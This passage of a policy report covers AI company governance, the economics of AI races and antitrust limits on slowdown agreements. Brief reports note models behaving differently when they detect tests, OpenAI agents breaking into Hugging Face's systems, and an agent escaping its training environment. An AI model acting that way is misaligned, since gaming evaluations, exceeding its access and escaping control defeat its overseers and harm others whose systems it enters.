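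The attorneys general can go to court to enforce these conditions, a check that benefit corporations normally lack, and OpenAI must notify them before it makes major changes to its governance. But an attorney general would need a lot of technical help, and some courage, to fight one of the world's most valuable companies over an unfinished test. Nearly all of the Foundation's directors also joined the company's board, so overruling the company would often mean reversing their own decisions. The safety committee is not publicly known to have halted a release against management's wishes.

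### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic gives outsiders some of the power over its board through a trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the trust as the company's main innovation, which supplements its status as a benefit corporation. The trust has seats for five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. The current trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs.

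The October filing added a rival source of power. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, sets out the five classes of shares:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | At most 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
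| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects directors for the trust's seats | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

Anthropic warns buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any shareholder vote. These investors therefore can't use their votes to make the company move faster or slower. An index fund that owns part of nearly every listed company might prefer three more months of testing, because an accident that cost $10 trillion would cause heavy losses in its other holdings, but it couldn't force Anthropic to wait.

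According to Ortutay, Anthropic's board has seven seats. The trust elects three directors on its own. Other shareholders elect three more, and the founders can choose all three because they have a majority of those votes. The trust nominates the seventh director, but a committee that the founders will probably control has to consent before anyone can appoint or remove that person.

If the trust's three directors on this board voted to wait for the testers and the founders' three voted to release, someone acceptable to both sides would cast the deciding vote. The trust had more formal power before the listing, because it could fill four of the seven seats. However, loops (2026) noted in October, in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, that one of those four seats had been empty since May and that the chief executive, Amodei, could break ties.

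The trustees cannot make the decision themselves either. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that they have no authority over daily management or strategy. Trustees who disliked a release would have to persuade the directors or try to replace them, and Gadinis doubts that the trustees could always replace a majority.

Outside shareholders would struggle to enforce the trust agreement. Rohan Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, reports that to sue, an investor or group must have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and must keep them until the lawsuit ends. In a company worth around $1 trillion, that stake would probably be worth tens of billions of dollars. The trustees, Anthropic and the founders' company have separate rights to enforce the agreement.

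When Anthropic introduced the trust, it said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. The founders' special share lapses once fewer than three of them have remained at Anthropic for 90 days, and he expects the trust to run the company after that.

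So far the trust has chosen directors, but it has not publicly removed one or stopped a release. Anthropic justifies the founders' power by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to the Reuters report in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). For now, investors and the public largely depend on the founders' judgement.

### What Anthropic told investors

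In a letter at the front of the filing, the founders say that they held back their most capable model until its safeguards were ready, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors". Companies rarely present lost sales to investors as a selling point. Anthropic also lists risks that could lead testers to the wrong answer even if they finish on time. Gadinis notes its warnings that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test, and that it doesn't monitor all of their uses. Anthropic also warns that it could lose track of its own processes because Claude writes most of its code.

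Mowshowitz thinks the company plays down the danger and its willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal business. The company told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it could use AI to improve its AI. He writes that it will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort.

Sharma advises boards to work out what a 90-day delay would cost before they approve a launch. Mowshowitz's figures allow a rough estimate for Anthropic, whose revenue rose by about $5 billion between the second and third quarters, to $16.8 billion. A delay that eliminated that growth for one quarter would have cost about 4% of the $131 billion the company had on hand.

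Anthropic could afford that once. Its commitments to buy computing power are a bigger obstacle. They total roughly $800 billion, or about twelve years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. To pay for them, Anthropic needs to keep growing quickly, which it can't do if it falls behind its rivals for long.

### The pause commitment

A published safety framework is easier to change than a share structure. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework published in September 2023, defined levels of capability and the safeguards that each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Two rivals adopted similar frameworks within months, according to Gadinis, and GovAI credits such frameworks with shaping laws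 in California, New York and the European Union.

Anthropic loosened the policy more than once. On May 14, 2025, it narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models so that it no longer covered the most sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that standard to. Anthropic may have had good technical reasons for the change, but the change came just before the old wording would have applied.

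On February 24, 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped its promise to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if development got ahead of its safety measures, according to Firstpost. Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Google had also cited competition when it dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons a year earlier.

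Anthropic (2026) presented the revision as an attempt to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, and regular risk reports with provision for outside review. The company argues that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace, which could leave the world less safe. This is a serious argument, but Anthropic could have raised it just as easily in 2023, when it made the promise and already had competitors.

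According to Sharma, the chief executive and a designated officer now make the final judgement on whether a risk assessment and the resulting plans are adequate. If management's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already create much of the risk, the board and the trust must both approve the report. This requirement applies only if management admits to relying on that argument.

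Critics focused more on the promise Anthropic had dropped than on its new procedures. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now regard all such promises by AI companies as worthless. The Wall Street Journal reported in a headline that Anthropic was dialling back its commitments, and attributed the change to competition. Mowshowitz considers this account oversimplified but not wrong.

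In Anthropic's defence, it had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and it announced the change openly. Anthropic says it then issued three more versions by the end of May, and a fourth followed in July, so an employee who wants to hold management to the policy first has to check which version is in force.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI added an exception to its Preparedness Framework, the policy under which it tests models for dangerous capabilities. If another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

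That last condition could prove weak. If a rival releases a model with no outside testing, OpenAI could cut its own testing from three months to two weeks and still be the more careful company. OpenAI would also judge for itself whether it had met the conditions.

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told Fortune (2025) that a race to the bottom was speeding up. OpenAI revised the categories of risk it had to assess before a release, removing persuasion, which included the risk that models could spread disinformation.

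OpenAI can reply that an honest exception is better than an absolute promise it would abandon under pressure. Outsiders at least know which conditions to ask about. But careless rivals know those conditions too, and the clause means that one company's lapse can weaken another company's rules.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

The week Anthropic gave up its pause commitment, it took a considerable risk to keep another promise, its ban on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The US defence department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) had asked AI companies in January 2026 for unrestricted access to their models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why Anthropic is suing the Pentagon*.

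These limits were narrow. Anthropic said that it had never objected to particular military operations and that military decisions belonged to the department. It argued that mass domestic surveillance could undermine democratic values and that current models were not reliable enough to run weapons without human oversight. Sean Parnell, a department spokesman, replied that the department did not want to build weapons that operate without human involvement. The department wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes", Security Management reports. Much of the dispute was therefore about whether the company or the government should decide how the model could be used.

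The department gave Anthropic until Friday, February 27, to comply or lose a $200 million contract, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic refused. That day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, according to Kancelaria Skarbiec's *Anthropic vs. Pentagon Lawsuit*, and the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

The contract was worth only about 1% of Anthropic's revenue for the first half of the year. The label was a greater threat. It effectively excluded the company from federal work, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank, and could drive away customers who were also military contractors. Anthropic's finance chief told a court that the company might lose billions of dollars in business. In March, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction against the government, but she left the underlying questions about surveillance and weapons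 open, as the Cato Institute notes.

Refusing also brought some benefits. Built In linked the dispute to reports of millions of users leaving ChatGPT for Claude, and Anthropic's revenue kept growing rapidly. So the refusal may not have hurt the company overall, though its executives couldn't have counted on that when they refused.

Anthropic's rivals did not insist on the same terms. OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of Trump's order. It said the contract contained limits similar to Anthropic's, but it accepted lawful use as the general standard and added firmer wording on surveillance only after criticism. xAI had agreed to lawful use without Anthropic's two exceptions. Anthropic's refusal kept its models out of work it objected to, but the Pentagon could get other models on less restrictive terms.

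This may be why one of Anthropic's promises passed the third test and the other did not. A company that refuses to help with surveillance stays out of it whatever its rivals do, but a company that pauses alone may lose its position and still not prevent the accident. Sincere executives could therefore keep the first promise and drop the second. The executives made both decisions, and neither the trust nor benefit-corporation status is publicly known to have forced them. The closest any of these devices has come to holding a leading developer to a promise it wanted to drop was in 2025, when OpenAI kept its nonprofit in control after two attorneys general became involved.

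## How competition affects a costly norm

A company that pauses falls behind only if its rivals carry on, so its decision depends on what it expects them to do. A small example from game theory, the mathematics of such decisions, shows when two rivals would both wait for their testers.

### Two firms and one norm

Suppose two AI companies each release a model every round, and each time keep or drop the norm of waiting for the testers. The table gives one firm's profit for a round. The figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.

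| | Rival keeps the norm | Rival drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps the norm | 10 | 4 |
| Firm drops it | 14 | 7 |

If both wait, each makes 10. If one releases early while its rival waits, it takes some of the rival's customers, so it makes 14 and the rival makes 4. If both release early, neither gets a lead and both sell a less reliable product, so each makes 7. In a single round, a firm does better by dropping the norm whatever its rival does, because 14 beats 10 and 7 beats 4. So both firms drop it and make 7 each, although each would have made 10 if both had waited.

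But AI companies release models repeatedly, so a firm can respond to a breach. Suppose each firm keeps the norm until the other drops it, then drops it permanently. Whether this threat deters a firm depends on d, the weight it gives to next round's profit relative to this round's. Keeping the norm forever is worth 10/(1 − d). Dropping it earns 14 in the first round and 7 in every later round, which is worth 14 + 7d/(1 − d). Keeping the norm is at least as profitable if 10 ≥ 14 − 7d, so d must be at least 4/7, or about 0.57.

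A firm's d is low if it is impatient or doubts that there will be a next round. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a study of language models in simulated AI races, uses a game with a 0.2 probability of ending after each round from the fifth onwards. Even a perfectly patient firm would then give the next round a weight of only 0.8. A company's d is much lower if it is running out of money or expects its next model to settle for good who leads the industry.

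Slow detection makes the norm harder to keep. If a breach goes unnoticed for two rounds, the firm that drops the norm earns 14 in both before retaliation starts. The condition becomes 10 ≥ 14 − 7d², so d must be at least the square root of 4/7, about 0.76. This is a problem for AI companies, which can see each other's releases but not each other's tests.

A larger profit from being the only company to drop the norm has a similar effect. If that profit rises from 14 to 20, d must be at least 10/13, or about 0.77. The profit could rise this much if most customers moved to whichever model came out first, or if a company could use an early lead to speed up its own research.

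A penalty, by contrast, doesn't rely on patience. Suppose each breach lowers the firm's payoff by 5. If the rival keeps the norm, the firm gets 10 for keeping it and 9 for dropping it. If the rival drops the norm, the firm gets 4 for keeping it and 2 for dropping it. Any penalty above 4 makes keeping the norm the better choice whatever the rival does. The penalty could be a fine, a cancelled contract or the loss of engineers who are hard to replace.

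Without a penalty, even very patient firms may fail to keep the norm, since a firm that expects its rival to drop it does best by dropping it too. Suppose a firm thinks its rival will either reciprocate or break the norm in every round. With d at 0.8, the firm should start by keeping the norm if it sees at least a 27% chance that the rival will reciprocate. With d at 0.6, that chance must be at least 86%. These thresholds illustrate Bicchieri's point about expectations, and they suggest that public promises and joint statements can matter even when they aren't binding, provided that rivals believe them.

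### A race that happens once

In the best-known model of an AI race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete once to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster.

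A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 minus its hostility towards that rival. At a hostility of 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster, and at 0 the team doesn't care who wins. Each team picks the safety level that is best for it, given what the others pick.

The paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster when the largest possible difference in capability counts for as much as abandoning every precaution:

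| Teams | Hostility | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every column of the table, the danger rises with the number of teams. When nobody knows who is ahead, for instance, each of five teams expects to win only one time in five, so it has less to lose by making its own AI riskier. The pattern doesn't hold when capability matters much more than it does in this table and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

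Less hostility between teams always improves safety, because each team minds losing to a rival less. Information about the teams' capabilities mostly reduces safety, because a team that learns it is weak cuts its precautions to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts them to stay ahead.

That does not contradict the two-firm game, in which secrecy made the norm harder to keep, because the secret there was a breach and the firms could punish it in later rounds. Armstrong and colleagues consider information about capability in a race where nobody can punish anyone afterwards. People who want AI companies to keep a testing norm should therefore care more about proof that testing has finished than about benchmark scores that show who is ahead.

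The model leaves out a good deal, some of which the original paper acknowledges. It assumes that all teams are equally hostile to each other, that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, and that a team gains from its own precautions only if it wins. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, notes its assumption that a disaster affects all firms equally. The model ignores harm to people outside the race. The percentages in the table shouldn't be read as forecasts, but the directions of the effects are plausible.

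### Five conditions for cooperation

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, start from a payoff table like the one above. The three of them, who worked at OpenAI at the time, add the probability that the rival will cooperate, and derive five conditions that make a firm more likely to cooperate itself:

- It trusts its rivals to cooperate.
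- It gains a lot if everyone cooperates (the 10 in the example is higher).
- It loses little if it cooperates and its rival doesn't (the 4 is higher).
- It gains little by exploiting a rival that cooperates (the 14 is lower).
- It does badly if nobody cooperates (the 7 is lower).

Trust-building measures such as shared research may achieve little until something reduces the temptation to break the norm. With the original figures, a firm does better in a single round by breaking the norm, however much it trusts its rival. If the payoff from breaking it alone falls from 14 to 9, perhaps because customers punish untested releases, the firm should keep the norm whenever it is more than 75% sure that its rival will.

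Askell and colleagues think AI is a hard case in some respects. When the leading companies are close together, each gains more by cheating and expects more cheating from the others. If progress becomes very rapid, the contest may look more like a single round than a repeated game. They also argue that drug companies don't race each other to the bottom on safety because they already face penalties for most of their failures, through regulation, liability and customers.

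They acknowledge several simplifications. Cooperation comes in degrees, and companies may break a norm without meaning to. Companies may also disagree about what counts as a breach, so one may think two weeks of testing is enough while its rival sees a broken promise and retaliates. They don't believe that companies care only about profit, but they assume it to examine the worst case. They warn that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can be self-fulfilling.

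### When a voluntary promise is enough

Later models include promises. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), developers choose whether to sign a safety agreement with a rival. Those that refuse may take risks without punishment, but a signatory that cheats is slowed down, either by the other signatory or by an outside institution. Developers copy whichever strategies have done well.

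Suppose unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development. Without agreements or punishment, developers end up working unsafely whenever the risk of disaster is between about 33% and 78%, although they would be better off as a group if they all worked safely. Voluntary agreements largely solve this problem if punishing a developer who breaks one harms the punisher much less than the violator. If it harms both equally, some developers sign agreements and break them anyway.

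This is encouraging for self-governance, but it relies on the model's convenient assumption that a disaster costs the risk-taker its profits and hurts nobody else. Under that assumption, developers that refuse to sign don't endanger those that do. In reality, an AI catastrophe could easily ruin firms that had been careful.

In two papers this year, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh examined a disaster that ruins every firm. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with what two executives said in January. Demis Hassabis thought he would support a pause if he knew that all his competitors would pause too. Dario Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In the paper's model, two firms that see each other's decisions immediately will both stop at or before a definite point, even without an agreement. If news of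 a stop travels slowly, the firms can end up racing forever, because a firm that stops can't be sure its rival will follow in time.

Fudenberg and Koh show that faster detection can also do harm when firms aren't sure their rivals are rational. A firm that will soon find out whether its rival has stopped may prefer to wait and stop second, and if both firms wait, neither stops. Stopping first becomes safe only when detection is faster still.

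*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a steady rate. There is a risk of disaster whenever the most advanced model is ahead of that research. Let α be the proportional rise in a firm's profit from one unit of its own progress, β the proportional fall from one unit of its rival's, and g the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Two firms that start level with safety research can keep to its pace only if the rate of disaster from racing is at least (1 − g)(α − β). If that rate is above (1 − g)α, it no longer makes sense for both to race forever. If α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. At rates between these cut-offs, firms may either race or hold back, depending on what they expect of each other.

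Firms restrain themselves when the danger is large enough to threaten their own profits. A smaller risk might horrify the public and still leave both firms racing, because they count only their own losses. Voluntary norms may therefore be least reliable against moderate dangers.

Restraint is even harder to sustain when firms can hide their models. If rivals see a model only when its developer deploys it, a cheating firm can build a lead before anyone reacts. Fudenberg and Koh find that, for moderate dangers, restraint breaks down if the delay before rivals see a model exceeds a certain length. They suggest that evaluators working inside companies could shorten this delay, which is a good argument for the access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September.

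Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, is more pessimistic about voluntary restraint. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan models three labs that each choose how much of their compute to spend on making AI more capable. In the model, the labs get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they take 69 months and the chance is 6%.

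Gan calculates how much a month of delay must improve safety before a lab will accept it. A racing lab accepts the delay only if it reduces the cumulative hazard (the monthly risk added up over the whole period) by 8.3 percentage points, whereas labs under a common rule would accept it for a reduction of 0.25 points. Competition for a commercial prize adds 7.5 points to the threshold, and each lab's neglect of the danger to the others adds 0.5. The racing threshold is 5.0 points with two labs and 10.6 with four. A voluntary pledge to go slowly would fail because each lab would gain by speeding up again.

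These figures come from an invented scenario. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of the contest so that the labs race at the assumed speed. The model therefore can't show that real labs would race that fast. Its labs also choose their research share once and never respond to each other, so they can't threaten retaliation. This is the main reason the model leaves less room for voluntary restraint than Fudenberg and Koh's work does. Which of the two is more realistic depends largely on whether AI companies can see their rivals' actions in time to react.

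A testing norm might help even if nobody can slow the race. In Gan's model, when every lab has to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, the labs respond by racing faster, but the chance of catastrophe still falls from 75% to about 54%.

Companies that can't trust each other to keep a pledge may want someone to force them all to keep it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) examines a developer of a general model and a second company that adapts the model for a particular use. In some cases, minimum safety standards for both companies make the product safer and leave both better off, so both have reason to ask for them. But a weak standard that binds only the second company can make the product less safe, because the developer then cuts spending on safety.

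Economists disagree about whether the risk of a sufficiently terrible disaster would by itself restrain companies. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race however large the catastrophe would be, because coming second is worth so little that they gain nothing by waiting. Whether a company holds back largely depends on whether it thinks its own restraint would prevent the disaster. Anthropic doubted that its restraint would do so when it dropped its pause commitment.

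### Companies outside the agreement

Even if two firms keep the norm between themselves, others might not join. Suppose that whenever both firms in the example wait, an outsider takes 2 from each, so each makes 8 instead of 10. They then need a d of at least 6/7, or about 0.86. If the outsider takes 3 or more from each, no amount of patience is enough, because waiting together earns them no more than racing.

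For American companies, the most obvious outsiders are Chinese developers. These companies also publish the strongest open models, also known as open-weight models. Estimates of how far such models trail the best closed ones vary:

| Estimate | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Its own index of capability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Artificial Analysis index, recent models | 2 to 3.5 months |
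| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

On December 3, Sebastian Raschka put the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best publicly available closed model. The lag is longer on private benchmarks, which may be more accurate because developers can tune a model to tests they have seen. In October, Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months for cyberattacks, one of the dangers that testers look for.

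With open-weight models four months behind, an American company that waited three months for its testers would release its model only a month before an open-weight model caught up. But its engineers could work on the next model in the meantime, so a norm that delays releases would shorten its lead much less than a pause in development would. The company might also keep most of its customers. According to Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, many people still pay for the most intelligent model even though open ones have improved, because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

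Open-weight models also limit what a delay can achieve. If a closed model can help with cyberattacks, holding it back gives software companies time to fix flaws in their products. That time ends when someone publishes an open model that can do the same, and by then retaliation is no use.

Openness could in theory remove the reason to race. If every lab published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and in Gan's model they would all slow to the pace set by the common rule. But in practice companies publish late and withhold a lot, and Gan notes that foreign rivals could read whatever they did publish.

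### Can a leader afford to wait?

People often respond to worries about China by saying that a company with a comfortable lead can accept some delay. Race models partly support this. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by its hostility, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader with twice the lead can be twice as safe. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a leader may pause while its rival catches up, provided that safety research isn't too far behind.

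*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result for two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence. When the states are nearly level, both race unless they think losing control of AI would be extremely harmful. When one is well ahead, it may pause, but the other may take the opportunity to race. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence until people can control it.

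There is a little experimental evidence that falling behind makes players take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players' positions in the race affected how often they chose unsafe development. However, the researchers found this in exploratory analysis rather than a planned test, and unsafe choices put only the player's own winnings at risk.

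Delay lowers a lab's chance of winning even when the lab is ahead. In Gan's model, a lab that is a year ahead of two equally matched rivals has a 55% chance of winning the commercial prize. If testing held up its progress by three months, its chance would fall to about 50%. The same delay would lower the chance of a lab level with its two rivals from 33% to about 29%. The leader would lose slightly more in percentage points, but it would still be the favourite.

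OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are much less than a year apart, so none has much of a lead to use alone. All three are a few months ahead of the best open-weight models, and they could use some of that time if they all waited. Their leaders' recent proposals for coordinated limits would require roughly that. If testing adds three months to each release but doesn't slow work on the next model, their lead over open-weight models shrinks by three months only once, rather than with every release.

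## Agreements between rivals to slow development, and antitrust law

If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all agreed to delay releases until their testers had finished, they would be competitors agreeing on when to sell their products. American law has restricted agreements between competitors since 1890. In September 2026 the heads of the leading developers publicly endorsed a slowdown, and four of their customers sued within a week.

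### From embedded evaluators to capability limits

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, argued that AI companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He wrote that AI had become so useful for building the next generation of AI that progress might become too fast for anyone to control. He was also alarmed that OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better behaved swarm could take over the entire internet.

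Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them in the extra time. He now believes that even one or two more years could greatly reduce the danger. He proposes that companies take the time they need to make their models safe, and that outsiders confirm they have done so. He does not propose to halt training.

Amodei's plan starts with embedded evaluators, outside teams that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give employee-like access. They would check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Some banks host government supervisors similarly. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Democratic governments would also seek agreements with authoritarian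 ones. ABC News reports that Amodei thought a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as producing biological weapons, would be the most feasible of these agreements, and that a speed limit on self-improving AI would be much harder to achieve.

Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis responded favourably the same day, but Altman and Amodei differed over the law. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that Amodei wanted the US government to mediate, or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or new legislation. On September 15 OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, disclosed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks, as Yildirim (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic,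 and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*.

In November Amodei turned to legislation with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes a law requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, and to pace development more generally. By then, evaluators had begun work at Anthropic.

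On November 30 Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They said that in September, after an agent escaped from its training environment, OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". A company can pause like this without an agreement with its rivals, though the claim that the pause hurt OpenAI competitively is the company's own.

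OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4 to the four tokens that actually come next. The geometric mean of these is 1/4, and the perplexity is its inverse, 4. Lower scores mean better prediction, and a model that predicted every token correctly with certainty would score 1, so a limit on capability would be a minimum score. Companies would all have to test on the same text and keep it out of their training data, because models are unusually good at predicting text they were trained on.

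Even if the score were accurate, the limit might be easy to get around. A company that had reached it might leave its model's predictions as they were and use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, to make the model much better at hacking.

| Proposal | What companies have promised | How others would see a breach | What would follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic has admitted them; OpenAI has said it will | Evaluators inside the company could report it | Public criticism, if the evaluators can publish |
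| Joint standards and limits on pace | Support in principle, but no figures | Evaluators could compare conduct with the standard | Not settled |
| Legal speed limits | Anthropic supports a law and has taken first steps voluntarily | Tests, audits and evaluators | Whatever penalty Congress enacts; no such law exists |
| Limits on capability relative to people | OpenAI endorses the idea but names no limit | Perplexity scores, with no named checker | Not settled |

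The promise of evaluators is the most concrete. No joint limit on pace is in force, so nobody faces a penalty for exceeding one.

### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". The Justice Department can bring criminal or civil cases under it. Customers can also sue, and they recover three times their losses if they win. A court must decide whether separate firms made an agreement and, if so, whether it restrains trade unreasonably.

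A company that acts alone does not violate section 1, even if it delays a new model by a year. Rivals also do not violate it just by behaving alike. In *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954), several film distributors each refused to supply new films to a suburban cinema in Baltimore. The Supreme Court held that their similar conduct did not by itself prove an agreement.

Companies can make an agreement without signing anything. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a Texas cinema chain had sent eight film distributors a letter that named all eight as recipients. The chain asked them to make other cinemas charge a minimum price for later showings of their films. The distributors largely complied, and the Supreme Court found a conspiracy because each knew that the others had received the same request.

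Antitrust law can conflict with the way shared norms work. On Bicchieri's account, people keep a norm because they expect others to keep it, and AI companies say they want assurance that their rivals will slow down before they do so themselves. The clearer that assurance is, the more it resembles an agreement under section 1 of the Sherman Act. Three companies that each decide to wait for testers because they respect a standard written by researchers have probably not made an agreement, but they almost certainly have if each promises to wait provided that the others do.

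### How courts weigh the effects

Some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, are so reliably harmful that courts condemn them without hearing about their benefits. Lawyers call these per se violations, and a plain agreement to restrict output is usually one of them. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, and *Ohio v. American Express* (2018) sets out the steps:

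1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement substantially harms competition.
2. The defendants offer a justification that concerns competition, for instance that the agreement makes a better product possible.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved the same benefit.

Companies that had agreed to wait three months for testing could argue at the second step that safer models are better products, which benefits the customers who had to wait. The companies would probably find it harder to get credit for an epidemic that the tests might prevent, because most of the people it would have killed do not buy AI models. A court might therefore count only a small part of the $10 billion that a delay was worth to the world in the earlier example.

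The Supreme Court rejected a public-safety argument for limiting competition in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to do cheap and dangerous work. The Court replied that judges applying the rule of reason may consider an agreement's effect on competition, but not whether competition itself is good. It wrote that an exception for dangerous goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute". It also upheld an order that stopped the society from officially calling competitive bidding unethical.

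The decision makes community-led norms that suppress competition hard to defend legally, however sincerely people hold them. But it does not outlaw professional ethics, and the Court accepted that ethical norms "may serve to regulate and promote this competition". In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Court sent back a case about a dentists' code that restricted advertising, because the lower court had condemned the code without examining it closely enough, and the dentists eventually won.

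An engineering society could presumably still tell its members to check their calculations, since clients could still compare engineers' prices and skill. A common standard for testing AI models resembles that rule. A limit on how fast models may improve is closer to a ban on competitive bidding among engineers, because it restricts one of the main ways AI companies compete.

Competitors can also use a public-spirited joint programme to avoid improving their products. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association over pollution controls. The carmakers had presented their joint work on exhaust fumes as a way to solve the smog problem sooner. The government alleged that they had conspired since 1953 to hold back the equipment, by sharing patents so that no company could gain an advantage from a better device and by agreeing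 not to install devices before a common date. The companies settled later that year without admitting guilt, under a court-enforceable consent decree that barred them from conspiring to delay pollution controls. No court ruled on the allegations, so the case is weaker legal authority than the engineers' case.

The carmakers allegedly held back a technology that protected the public, while AI companies propose to hold back one that may endanger it. This difference is important, but it depends on exactly what the AI companies agree to. A broad limit on progress could delay safer models along with dangerous ones. Companies also have less reason to exceed a common standard once they know that none of their rivals will.

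### *Buist v. Anthropic*

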